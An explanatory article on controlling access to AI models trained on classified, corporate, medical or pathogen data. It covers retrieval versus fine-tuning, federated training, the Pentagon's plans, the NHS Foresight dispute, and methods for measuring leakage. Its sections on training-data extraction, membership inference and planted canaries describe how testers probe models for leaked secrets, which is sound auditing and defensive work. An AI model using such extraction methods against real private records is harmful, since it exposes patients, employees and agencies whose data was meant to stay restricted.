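# Access controls and oversight for AI models trained on restricted data

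## What changes when restricted data is used to train a model

Access controls for an artificial intelligence (AI) model are the rules and technical barriers that determine who can use it. Oversight is the checking of that use by the model's operator or an outsider. Both become difficult when the model has learned from restricted data, which only approved people may see because it is classified, a company secret, private or hazardous. Intelligence agencies, drug companies, hospitals and laboratories hold such data, and a model trained on it can be much more useful to their staff than a general-purpose one. The model may also leak the data or help someone do harm with what it has learned. The data owner (the body with authority over the dataset) may therefore allow only approved people to use the model, making it a restricted model. Some models are restricted for their abilities alone, regardless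 of their training data.

### Protecting a document

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets three conditions for access to classified information. An agency must have found the person eligible, which is commonly called having a clearance. The person must also have signed a nondisclosure agreement. Finally, the person must need the specific information for an authorised government task, a condition known as need-to-know, so a clearance alone is not enough. For especially vulnerable material, agencies can add compartments, which are sets of restricted data that each have a short list of approved people.

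Access controls on classified information depend on labels. Officials mark a classified document Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to how much damage its disclosure could do, and mark each portion as classified or unclassified. These markings still apply when the content is reused in a new document. For example, an analyst who summarises five secret reports must carry their markings over to the summary, list the five sources and apply the longest of their secrecy periods.

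Companies use a similar but less formal process. In systems such as SharePoint or Google Workspace, each document has an access control list, which names the people and groups who may read it. When an employee tries to open a file, the system checks the employee's identity against the list and opens the file or refuses. The result does not depend on how the employee phrases the request, and an auditor can check it afterwards.

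Classification labels on documents are often wrong. Hundreds of US defence officials have the authority to classify information, and the military has acknowledged high error rates and frequent over-classification, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. A data owner who sorts documents by label before training a model will therefore missort some of them.

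### From documents to weights

A language model consists of code and weights, which are numbers (often many billions of them) set during training. A training program gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, compares the prediction with the real continuation, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real continuation more likely. The program repeats this across the whole collection, and every document adjusts the same weights. No part of the finished file corresponds to a particular report or paragraph, so there is nowhere to put the marking that a report used to carry.

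Developers usually train a model in two stages. The first and much larger stage, pretraining, uses a vast general dataset to give the model its command of language and broad knowledge. The second, fine-tuning, continues the training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Developers normally add restricted data during fine-tuning, because an agency or company can start from an existing model instead of paying to build one.

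*Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft paper on access control inside companies, gives the example of Bob, an employee outside the personnel department who cannot open its files on pay policy. His company fine-tunes a model on data that includes those files, then gives everyone access to the model. Bob asks about pay, perhaps innocently, and receives an answer that draws on files he is not allowed to read. Even a paraphrase of the files would disclose the policy. Bhatt and colleagues write that training on several departments' data without regard to permissions "flattens internal data silos".

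Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, expects the same in intelligence work. He told the journalist Erik German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, that an Iraq analyst has no legitimate reason to read reports from covert sources on Chinese military technology. "Compartmentalization goes out the window," he said, if every analyst's AI assistant has learned all of an agency's secrets.

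A language model does not by default apply the permissions that the file system used to apply. It has no built-in way to distinguish one user from another, and *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) adds that it may answer the same question differently depending on the wording. Filtering the answers does not solve the problem either. Many companies already run software that scans outgoing text for sensitive patterns, such as health or financial details. This software can recognise an account number, but it cannot determine whether a sentence about pay came from a file that Bob is allowed to open, because nothing connects the sentence to its source.

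Training destroys the labels on the individual sources, but a data owner can still put one label on the whole model. Some do, under the rule that a model takes on the permissions of its data. Even the strictest label among the sources may be too low for the model. Obama's order allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal a connection that none of them reveals alone, and a model trained on thousands of files is arguably an extreme case of such a compilation.

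Two techniques preserve more of the documents' original labelling. One uses adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, trained separately, that an operator can attach to a model or remove. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a system called AdapterSwap, in which each access level has its own adapters and the software selects among them when someone uses the model. Labels then apply to adapters, which is less precise than labelling every document but more precise than giving the whole model a single label.

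Retrieval keeps restricted documents out of training. When a user asks a question, a search program fetches relevant documents from a library and gives them to the model to read. The program can check the user's permissions first. In German's account of such a system, the Iraq analyst's library would contain no classified documents on China, and the model would not have been trained on any.

Data owners also have to choose how people access the model. With hosted access, users send questions to a service that the operator runs and never receive the weights. An operator that distributes the weights loses most of its ability to monitor how people use the model or to withdraw it.

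### Four kinds of restricted data

Classified reports have the most elaborate rules. Until recently, the US military let AI models process these reports but did not allow models to be trained on them. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified material, including surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

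A model trained on a drug company's internal research reports could find profitable connections that no employee had noticed, and a competitor who obtained the model could find them too. Emily Harding, who researches defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described the dilemma to German as a Catch-22: a model given too little data cannot do its job, but one given enough contains too much sensitive information. Company secrets like these reports have to stay inside the company, and many also have to stay inside one department, as Bob's case shows.

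A leak of private patient or genomic records would usually hurt the patient, not the data owner. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gives approved researchers access to human genomic records for particular projects. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) treats a generative model that they develop from these records, including its weights, as a derivative of the data. The researchers may share the model only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes. These restrictions are meant to prevent leaks through memorisation, in which a model stores particular training data in a form that can later appear in its answers. In a related request for public comment, NIH warned that generative tools may memorise the underlying data and leak it when people keep and share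 the tools.

Functional data on pathogens is hazardous. It records what a pathogen does, such as how tightly a variant of a virus binds to human cells or how well it evades antibodies. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) single out this data because cells and bodies are so complicated that a genetic sequence alone is a poor guide to how easily a virus spreads or how sick it makes people. A model may need functional data to learn how sequences relate to these traits. This is an assumption, and they acknowledge that several existing models predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. They would leave the vast majority of biological data fully open and restrict the rest in graded levels.

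### Two reasons to restrict a model

A model trained on restricted data may reveal that data, which is a confidentiality problem, or do something harmful that it learned from the data, which is a capability problem. Either problem can occur without the other, although some models pose both and people often treat them as one.

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its patients' letters so that it can draft new ones. Drafting letters is a harmless skill that public models already have, but if a user types a patient's name and the model completes the sentence with that patient's diagnosis, the hospital has a data breach. Now suppose a laboratory trains a model entirely on published papers and public databases, and the model becomes good at proposing mutations that would help a virus escape a vaccine. Extracting the training data would reveal only public information, so the danger lies entirely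 in what the model can do. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that such cases are common, because people can assemble many dangerous things from information that is innocuous or has legitimate uses.

Experiments with Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, suggest that a model can gain an ability from data without disclosing that data. Its developers excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) from the training data, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some members of the Bloomfield and colleagues team later fine-tuned it on sequences from human-infecting viruses. It became better at predicting other human-infecting viruses that were not in the fine-tuning data, so it was not just repeating stored sequences. It also became better at predicting which variants of the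 COVID-19 virus would escape immunity.

The remedies differ because memorisation and ability depend on the training data in different ways. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, use a memorisation score that Feldman introduced in 2020. In words, for a record *i*:

memorisation of *i* = (probability that the model gets *i* right when the training data includes *i*) − (probability that it gets *i* right when the training data leaves *i* out)

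If a hospital trained its model many times, with and without a letter about a patient with a rare disease, 90 percent of the versions trained on the letter might complete the diagnosis correctly, compared with 5 percent of the others. The letter's score is the difference, 0.85, and leaving out the letter would remove nearly all of the risk to this patient. By contrast, a model might answer questions about one of a thousand papers on how viruses bind to cells equally well with or without that paper, because the other 999 contain the same lesson. That paper's score is close to zero, and removing it would leave the model's ability intact.

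Differential privacy is a training method that provably limits how much any one record can change the model. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that a model trained this way needs essentially no further work when someone asks for a single record to be removed, although the guarantee weakens for larger groups of records. Removing a whole subject would still take substantial changes, because the model may have learned the subject without memorising any one example of it. Differential privacy is therefore reasonable for the hospital to try, but it would do almost nothing about the laboratory's virus model. The possible remedies there are to leave out an entire body of data, train the model to refuse certain requests, or control who can use it. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety (2025)* likewise treats removing particular data points as relatively straightforward and removing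 abilities as the hardest case, since an ability comes from a combination of many basic competencies rather than an identifiable set of examples.

Concerns about confidentiality and capability also call for different lists of approved users. If the concern is confidentiality, anyone allowed to see all the records can use the model, because it can't reveal any secrets that were off limits to them before. That permission is not enough if the concern is capability, because a model may help people do things they could never have worked out from reading the data. Conversely, a virologist trusted with the virus model has no claim to see patients' letters. The two concerns also differ in how much errors matter, since a pathogen design that doesn't work may be harmless, but a false statement about someone's health can still violate that person's privacy.

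### The order of the decisions

A data owner first has to decide whether to train on the data, since retrieval may be good enough and training is hard to undo. If the owner trains a model, someone needs to measure how much of the data users can extract from it, because the owner can give more people access to a model that leaks little. The owner can then decide who may use the model, based on confidentiality, capability or both, and whether one system can serve people with different permissions.

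A list of approved users does little to restrict access if somebody can copy the weights and run the model elsewhere, so the operator has to prevent copying. Approved users and the operator's own staff can misuse the model too, so somebody has to oversee them, but most outsiders cannot do so when the model or its data is secret. Where confidentiality is the concern, the data's owner is an obvious candidate to have the final say. But a model with a dangerous ability may have learned everything from public sources, in which case there is no data owner to ask.

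## Choosing between training on the data and letting the model look it up

A data owner can let a model use restricted data without training on it by having the model retrieve documents as needed. Fine-tuning lets a model draw on all of the data at once, but it gives everyone who uses the model the same access to that data. If several owners each hold part of the data, federated training lets them train one model together without handing over their files.

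### One question through a retrieval system

Before the model can look anything up, software converts the agency's files into plain text and cuts them into passages. A small model then turns each passage into a list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a search for "warships" can find a report that only mentions "naval deployments". A vector database stores the lists together with their passages. Some companies specialize in preparing the files. German describes how Raymond's company, Unstructured, converts everything from handwritten field notes to obscure classified file formats.

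German's example is an Iraq analyst who wants the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. A typical system would handle her question like this:

1. The analyst signs in and types the question. The system determines what she may read, in this case a library of reports related to her work on Iraq.
2. The system turns the question into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of the passages in that library.
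3. It picks the closest passages, such as recent classified reports on naval deployments, and adds their text to the question.
4. A commercial model such as Google's Gemini, running on secure servers, reads the question and the passages and writes an answer.
5. When the session ends, the system deletes the question and the answer, so nobody can use them to train a later model.

The security of the arrangement rests on how the system selects the passages:

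passages that the model reads = the *k* passages closest in meaning to the question, among those that this user may see

Here *k* is a number the operator sets. Suppose, to use an example of Raymond's, the analyst asks for the real names of all the informants in some part of Asia. Neither her library nor the model's training data contains them, so the model can't reveal them however she words the question, though it might invent a name.

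This works only if the system checks permissions before the model reads anything. If an operator instead searched all of the agency's files and screened the answers afterwards, the screening software would run into the same problem as the software at Bob's company.

Retrieval also makes corrections easy. If an agency withdraws a report, it can delete the report from the library, and later answers will not draw on it. A new ship count is available as soon as somebody adds it. The system can also list the reports behind an answer, so the analyst can check them and carry over their classification markings. A model fine-tuned on the same reports might give the count as of its training date, with no way to trace the number to a source.

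The weaknesses of retrieval are mostly those of the filing system it relies on. If an official mislabels a report, the wrong people can retrieve it. The library is also a searchable copy of the agency's secrets, which makes it worth stealing. The model also has to run somewhere safe, because a document given to an ordinary commercial service could end up in future training data or in temporary storage that the provider can see, as German points out.

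Retrieval keeps the drawbacks of need-to-know as well as its benefits. If the answer to a question about Iraq depends on a Chinese arms sale, the analyst will get an answer that leaves it out, and she may not realise anything is missing.

### What training adds

A search returns passages that resemble the question, so it does poorly when the answer is spread over thousands of files, none of which looks relevant alone. Fine-tuning suits this case better because the model can learn patterns that don't appear in any single file. Fine-tuning can also teach a model an organisation's jargon, or how to interpret data that was rare in its original training, such as images from a particular sensor.

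For some tasks, retrieval can hardly replace training. A model that predicts a patient's next illness needs to have learned how illnesses follow one another in millions of other patients, and giving it a few similar records would be a poor substitute. Retrieval is much better suited to answering questions about particular reports, because the user wants the contents of a document and training is an expensive and unreliable way to store them.

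An owner can also combine the two approaches by fine-tuning a model on material that every user may read, such as glossaries and old unclassified reports, and keeping the secrets in the library that the model searches. The model would then learn the language of the work without learning anything that some of its users aren't allowed to see.

### Training one model with several owners

Drug companies have each spent decades measuring how molecules affect proteins and cells. A model that predicts these effects improves with more measurements, so the companies have a strong reason to train one together. But the measurements are among their most valuable secrets, and none of them wants to put its files on a shared server.

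In federated training, the files stay where they are and the model travels. Each owner receives a copy of the current model, trains it briefly on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the weights. A central server combines the changes and sends out the improved model, and the cycle repeats. In the most common version:

new weights = old weights + average of the owners' changes, with each owner counted in proportion to its number of records

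Ten companies, including AstraZeneca, Bayer and Novartis, tried this from 2019 to 2022 in a European project called MELLODDY. *MELLODDY* (Heyndrickx et al., 2023) describes the results. The companies' combined data contained more than 2.6 billion measurements, covering over 21 million molecules and over 40,000 types of test.

The project divided the model into two parts. All ten companies trained the lower layers, which turn a molecule's structure into a general description. Each company had its own upper layers, which used that description to predict the results of its own tests. Each company kept its upper layers in-house, so it did not have to tell its competitors what it was testing for. Even the changes to the shared layers could have revealed confidential information, so the companies combined them cryptographically, and the server could read only their total.

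Every company got better predictions overall than from a model trained only on its own data. The gains were largest for tests of safety and of how the body absorbs and breaks down a drug. More data kept improving the predictions, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

MELLODDY is good evidence that rivals can train a model together and all benefit. It is weaker evidence that their data stays secret, because federated training mainly protects the files during training. Afterwards, every partner holds layers trained on its competitors' data, and the risk that a partner could extract something from them would have to be measured. MELLODDY's model also predicts numbers, whereas a language model trained the same way on ten agencies' reports could reveal what it had learned in plain English to anyone allowed to use it. The agencies would not have to pool their files, but federated training would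 do nothing to keep their secrets separate in the finished model.

### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The US military has so far relied on letting models read restricted data rather than training them on it. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that Anthropic's model Claude sat "on top" of existing software and appeared only in certain tightly controlled parts of a classified system. The military has also used such models to analyse targets in Iran.

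In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a copy of a company's model would be trained on the data in a data centre accredited for classified work. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. Before using classified data, the Pentagon would test how well models perform with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images. The plan would be new for language models, since earlier contracts covered only older image-recognition models and commercially available data.

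Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* names OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants. It suggests the models could give more accurate and detailed answers, for example about situations that resemble past events the public never learned of.

Keeping the trained copy inside the military should prevent its secrets from reaching the public through the companies' ordinary products, but it does not stop them from reaching the wrong people in the military. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, warned in the original report that if the whole department used the same model, staff could get information from it that they were not cleared to see.

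This is Raymond's objection about compartments again. His company sells the main alternative to training, so he has an interest in the answer, but his objection follows from how training works. An agency could train separate adapters for each compartment, but then it wouldn't have one military model for everyone.

A recent law may add to the problem. Carahsoft's *Intelligence Community Technology by Policy IAA FY26*, a vendor's summary of the 2026 intelligence authorisation act, lists a requirement that US intelligence agencies share custom models and their weights with each other where feasible. Sharing avoids paying for the same work twice. But an agency that shares a model trained on its own secret reports may be sharing the reports too, so a lot will depend on what counts as "feasible".

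The reply to Raymond is the other half of Harding's Catch-22, that a model without access to the data cannot do its job. This is a strong argument against giving a model no access at all, but a much weaker one against retrieval, because a model that uses retrieval can still read the relevant reports. It misses only what it could have learned by training on all of them together.

The need to train a model on restricted data is easily confused with the need to connect it to more systems. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. That is a large difference, though it is one anonymous person's estimate. The official blamed missing connections, since GenAI.mil, the military's in-house platform, could not run agents or work inside an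 email inbox. Better connections would fix that without training a model on classified data.

The case for training on classified data depends on how much training adds to a good retrieval system, and there seems to be no public measurement of that. The Pentagon could measure it in the trial on unclassified data by running both methods on the same tasks. The trial could not reveal much about leaks between departments, because nobody in the Pentagon is barred from seeing commercial satellite images.

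The Pentagon has announced deployments of AI on classified networks, but whether any training on classified data has begun is not publicly known. In May 2026 it cleared eight companies to run their AI on networks that handle secret and more highly classified data, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). By September it had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Anthropic, with which it was in a legal dispute, to other companies' models. Vincent describes the models on GenAI.mil as "government-tuned", but that platform handles unclassified work. Fortune (2026) reports that the military version of ChatGPT offered there keeps its data within its own environment and does not use it to train models.

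The lack of any announcement is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because a decision to train on secret reports would probably be secret too. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Under these contracts, each worth up to $200 million, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes for uses that included military intelligence. The government blacked out much of the text.

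### Permission to train: the Foresight case

The Pentagon can authorize the use of its own reports, but health services hold records about other people, often collected by somebody else for a particular purpose. In England, a dispute arose when the people responsible for such records learned that a health service had already trained a model on them.

Foresight predicts a patient's future medical events from their past diagnoses, procedures and medications, much as a language model predicts words. Ball (2025), in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, reports that the project used Llama 2, an open model from Meta. Researchers at University College London and King's College London tried an earlier version in two groups of London hospitals, then trained a much larger one on records of about 57 million people, covering more than 10 billion medical events between November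 2018 and December 2023.

The technical controls were strict. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the researchers worked inside the health service's Secure Data Environment, a trusted research environment (a secured computing service where approved researchers can work on data but cannot take it out). The trained model also stays there. Amazon and the software company Databricks supplied computing power but could not see the data, the model or its outputs. Before any results leave, a member of NHS staff checks that they could not identify a patient.

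The researchers announced the project on 7 May 2025. Doctors' representatives learned, apparently from this publicity and not from NHS England, that the training data included general practitioners' records, which the health service had collected for COVID-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners wrote to NHS England questioning whether the project was lawful. The committee was "very surprised and extremely concerned", according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. It asked NHS England to stop processing the data and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. In early June NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

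*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health, 2025) reports that NHS England defended how it approved the work, saying the research took place under a data sharing agreement that a group representing the GP profession had reviewed. But the campaign group medConfidential argues in a complaint to the regulator, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), that the GP group discussed the agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before the Foresight project began in 2023. It adds that the group's published minutes never mention an AI model.

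Both accounts may be true. The agreement covered a broad programme on heart disease and COVID-19 run by the charity Health Data Research UK, and a board at the charity approved individual projects. The GPs' representatives could therefore have reviewed the agreement without hearing of Foresight. The dispute is then about whether permission for the programme covered this model. NHS England presents Foresight as a way to predict health outcomes following the pandemic. But the researchers' examples included heart attacks and hospital admissions in general, and it is hard to see how a tool for predicting those is mainly COVID-19 research.

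NHS England replaced each person's name, address, date of birth and NHS number with a code, but medConfidential says it left every other field unchanged. A woman who has given birth three times probably has a unique combination of delivery dates, and anyone who recognised those dates could read the rest of her history. The risk of identification affects consent because NHS England generally does not apply patients' national opt-outs to data it considers de-identified. According to medConfidential, the GP dataset excluded patients who had registered a separate opt-out with their GP, but the national opt-out did not apply because of a pandemic exception. If Foresight was not pandemic research, it is doubtful that the exception covered it.

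The dispute has changed how NHS England approves projects, though Foresight's future is still undecided. According to medConfidential's account of official minutes, NHS England stopped letting the charity's board approve projects by itself and sent the pending ones to its own advisory group on data. The group declined to support most of them.

Foresight appears to be still on hold. NHS England's project page, last edited on 14 July 2025, describes it as paused, and the review seems to have no published outcome. The ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), a log entry from September, shows that the regulator withheld some of its correspondence with NHS England about the model. In November the government was planning to open the pandemic GP data to research on other subjects, despite doctors' objections, according to a Digital Health report carried by MediFormatica. Nobody asked the 57 million people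 in Foresight's data for consent, but the title of the planned order, "GP Data for Consented Research", suggests that it concerns patients who have agreed to take part in studies.

### Consent to training and a say over the model

The doctors objected that nobody had given permission to train on the records. In Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*, Kamila Hawthorne, who chaired the Royal College, said that GPs are legally responsible for their patients' data and wanted to be sure that nobody was using it "beyond its scope". NHS England answered mainly with assurances about security. Its controls are a good reason to think that the model will not leak, but they do not make up for missing permission.

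Permission to train a model does not determine how the model may be used afterward. A patient might be happy for researchers to learn from her records but object if an insurer used the resulting model to set her premiums. Another patient might object to the training itself, even if the model never leaves the health service. Foresight's researchers hoped to add doctors' notes and blood tests, use the model for purposes other than COVID-19 and test it in other countries. Adding notes would require a new request for permission because it involves more data. Using the existing model for a new purpose might require no new data, so a rule about access to records alone might not cover it.

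An owner can close this gap by attaching conditions to the model when it gives permission to train. NIH already does this for models trained on its genomic records. A consortium of companies could agree in advance on who may use the shared model, whether a member that leaves can keep its copy, and who decides whether to sell the model. For patient records, the agreement could specify the permitted uses and who must approve new ones. Members of the public helped approve and shape Foresight, which gave patients some voice, but a few volunteers on a panel cannot consent for 57 million people.

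These terms are much easier to settle before training. When NHS England paused Foresight, the researchers had already trained a model, and stopping work does not remove the GP records from its weights. If the review finds that the permission was inadequate, NHS England could ask for permission after the fact, delete the model, or retrain it without the disputed records. With a retrieval system, NHS England could have cut off access to the records.

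## Measuring how much of its training data a model gives away

Before deciding who may use a trained model, a data owner needs to know how much of the training data those users could extract. Researchers can measure some kinds of leakage quite precisely, at least in small models. They have found that models leak anywhere from almost none to almost all of the secrets tested, depending mainly on how often a secret appears in the data and how the developers trained the model.

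### Three kinds of leak

The easiest leak to measure is verbatim recall, in which a model reproduces part of its training data word for word. A tester only has to compare the model's answers with the original text.

A model can also paraphrase restricted content, as in the case of Bob and the pay policy. Bhatt and colleagues point out that this can happen even if the model hasn't memorised any document exactly, because it generalises from everything it saw on the subject. Comparing strings of text won't catch a paraphrase, so someone who knows the policy has to judge each answer. This is slow, and nearly all published rates count exact or nearly exact copies instead.

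The last kind is membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour that a particular record was in its training data. This can reveal private information even if the contents of the record stay secret. For example, if a clinic trains a model only on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a man's record was in the training set learns that he has HIV.

### How much a model can store

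In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated the total amount that a model can memorise. They trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. They measured the amount stored as the number of bits saved by using the trained model to encode the strings. As they added more strings, storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

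At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a model of this size whose training text took up about 7 terabytes, so it can't have memorised more than a tiny part of it. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller. A hospital's 26,000 discharge letters, at 5 kilobytes each, would take up 130 megabytes, and even a model with 1 billion weights could store about 450 megabytes. Pretraining will already have used some of that capacity, but a data owner can't assume that the model is too small to memorise the fine-tuning data.

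Adapters hold less because they have fewer weights. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, found that LoRA adapters, the most common kind, store 2 to 3.4 bits per weight. An adapter with 550,000 weights held about 1.4 million bits, which is far too little for the hospital's letters but in principle enough for some 40,000 ten-digit phone numbers. These figures depend on the model and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels instead of random text and got only about 0.8 bits per weight.

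Capacity is only an upper limit, and how much of it a model uses to store secrets depends on the type of training. Tan and colleagues planted secret numbers in the answers of a training set. Ordinary fine-tuning, which teaches a model to predict those answers, stored 92 percent of the information in two-digit secrets and 60 percent of that in eight-digit ones. Reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and a program rewards the good ones, stored none of it, because the model rarely or never produced a secret that the program could reward.

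### How often fine-tuned models repeat their data

Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia, a model with 1.4 billion weights, on a million short passages at a time. Training went through the data only once. They counted a passage as memorised if the model could reproduce 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of it exactly, and they left out passages that the model could already reproduce before fine-tuning. The rates for different kinds of text were:

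| Fine-tuning data | Passages memorised |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.015% |
| Books | 0.053% |
| Mathematics pages | 0.31% |
| Computer code | 2.6% |
| Chatbot conversations | 4.1% |
| Company emails (Enron) | 4.6% |

The last figure is the most worrying for a company or agency, because its internal files probably look more like Enron's emails than like novels. Emails reuse templates, disclaimers and forwarded text, and a model is more likely to memorise text that is repeated.

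Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of repetition. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, with between 1 and 50 copies of each, and trained four models of 1 to 2 billion weights on three passes through the data. The testers had the text that came before each secret. With Llama 3.2, they recovered 16 percent of the secrets that appeared five times and 95 percent of those that appeared 20 times. With Gemma 2, they recovered 47 percent at five copies. With Gemma 3, they recovered almost none at ten copies but 62 percent at 50. Since similar models differ this much, an owner has to test the model it plans to use.

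Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 real German hospital discharge summaries and looked for people's names in the output. How often a name appeared in the data explained less than 24 percent of the variation in how often it leaked. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, yet the model memorised them only when the researchers raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) about tenfold.

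The two studies' results probably conflict because their models were trained on different tasks. Noor and colleagues' models had to output the planted secrets during training, whereas the hospital models had to write follow-up plans, and a name in a header does not help with that. Repetition seems to matter most when the model is learning to write the repeated text. A model trained to draft complete letters, names included, would therefore probably leak more than one trained only to sort letters by department.

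Larger models usually memorise more. Borkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights, and their results imply that a tenfold increase in size multiplies memorisation by 2.5 to 7. But *TRAP* (2026), which studied student essays, job applicants' files and clinical case reports, found no consistent effect of size as long as training stopped once the model no longer improved on unseen data. Training past that point increased memorisation, as did small datasets and high learning rates. Developers control all of these, so they can avoid some leakage without giving up much.

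### Telling whether a record was in the data

Researchers score a membership test by the chance that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran the largest trial of such tests for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025). They trained more than 4,000 models, with up to 1 billion weights each, on subsets of a collection of up to 100 million web texts, so that they could compare models that had seen a given text with models that had not. Few attackers could afford to train so many models. Even so, when models had seen each text once, as is common in pretraining, the test's score never reached 0.7, and on the largest model it was 0.55. When a smaller model saw half as many texts twice each, the score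 rose from 0.62 to 0.74.

The test does poorly because each record has very little influence on a model trained on so many. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models were trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether an average record was included. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes newer tests that address this problem by combining the weak signals from many records. Such a test might show that a developer had used a newspaper's archive, even if it couldn't confirm the use of any single article.

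Fine-tuning offers less protection because the datasets are smaller and developers often train on them several times. In one set of experiments by Noor and colleagues, a membership test scored above 0.96 on several fine-tuned models, but only 0.51 to 0.74 with other training settings.

Even if a membership test can tell which records a model was trained on, the model won't necessarily recite them. When Noor and colleagues used the same test to predict which planted secrets they could recover, it scored 0.54, barely better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues likewise found no correlation between the two kinds of leak. The HIV clinic therefore needs a membership test, and an agency worried about its informants' phone numbers needs to test whether the model recites them.

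### Planting test strings

Testing recall with real secrets is difficult because a model may guess them. Szep and colleagues found that the largest model they tested, a 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, gave 51 names correctly before they fine-tuned it on the hospital's reports and 40 afterwards. Most of those 40 may be guesses based on common names and context.

A tester can avoid this problem by planting random strings, which researchers call canaries, in the data before training. The tester might write "The archive code is" followed by six random digits, and add this sentence to the training data about as many times as a real secret would appear. There are a million possible codes. After training, the tester has the model calculate how likely each one is to complete the sentence, and ranks them from most to least likely. Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *DOMBA*, are among those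 who use this method, which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2019 along with a score called exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidate strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

If the planted code ranks first among about a million candidates, its exposure is 20 − 0 = 20 bits, the highest possible score. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits, so the model has narrowed the search a thousandfold without revealing the code outright. A code that the model has not memorised will typically rank near the middle of the list and score about 1 bit.

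A high exposure score does not mean the model will produce the string when someone asks for it. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, exposure predicted only moderately well which strings a model produced, scoring 0.69 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Testers should therefore also count how many planted strings the model produces.

Planted strings have to resemble the real secrets in length, position in a document and number of copies. They also have to be in the data before training starts, so NHS England can't plant any in Foresight now without retraining it.

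A tester could adapt the method to detect paraphrased training data by planting an invented fact instead of a random code, which can only show verbatim copying. Bob's company could add several differently worded memos about a bonus scheme that does not exist, then ask the model about bonuses. Any answer that described the scheme would have to come from the memos, however the model phrased it.

### What a clean test proves

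Suppose a tester sends a model 3,000 probes and none produces a leak. If each probe had a probability *p* of causing a leak, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.001, so the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true leak rate is below about 0.1 percent. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of clean probes.

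Even a low leak rate can produce many leaks when many people use the model. If staff send it 10,000 similar queries a day, a rate of 0.1 percent would mean 10 leaks a day, and the test can't rule out that rate. To lower the limit to one leak a day, the tester would need 30,000 probes without a leak.

The calculation also assumes that the probes are independent and resemble the queries people will send. Someone trying to extract secrets will look for the kinds of question that work best, which the tester may never have tried. A test that finds no leaks is therefore better evidence about what ordinary staff would see than about what a determined spy could extract.

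### Limiting the influence of each record

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that holds whatever questions people ask. Suppose that datasets D and D′ differ by one record. Training is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models:

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can affect the result, and smaller values are stricter. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions, omitted from the examples below. Developers usually meet the condition by capping how much any one record can change the weights at each step, then adding random noise to the combined change.

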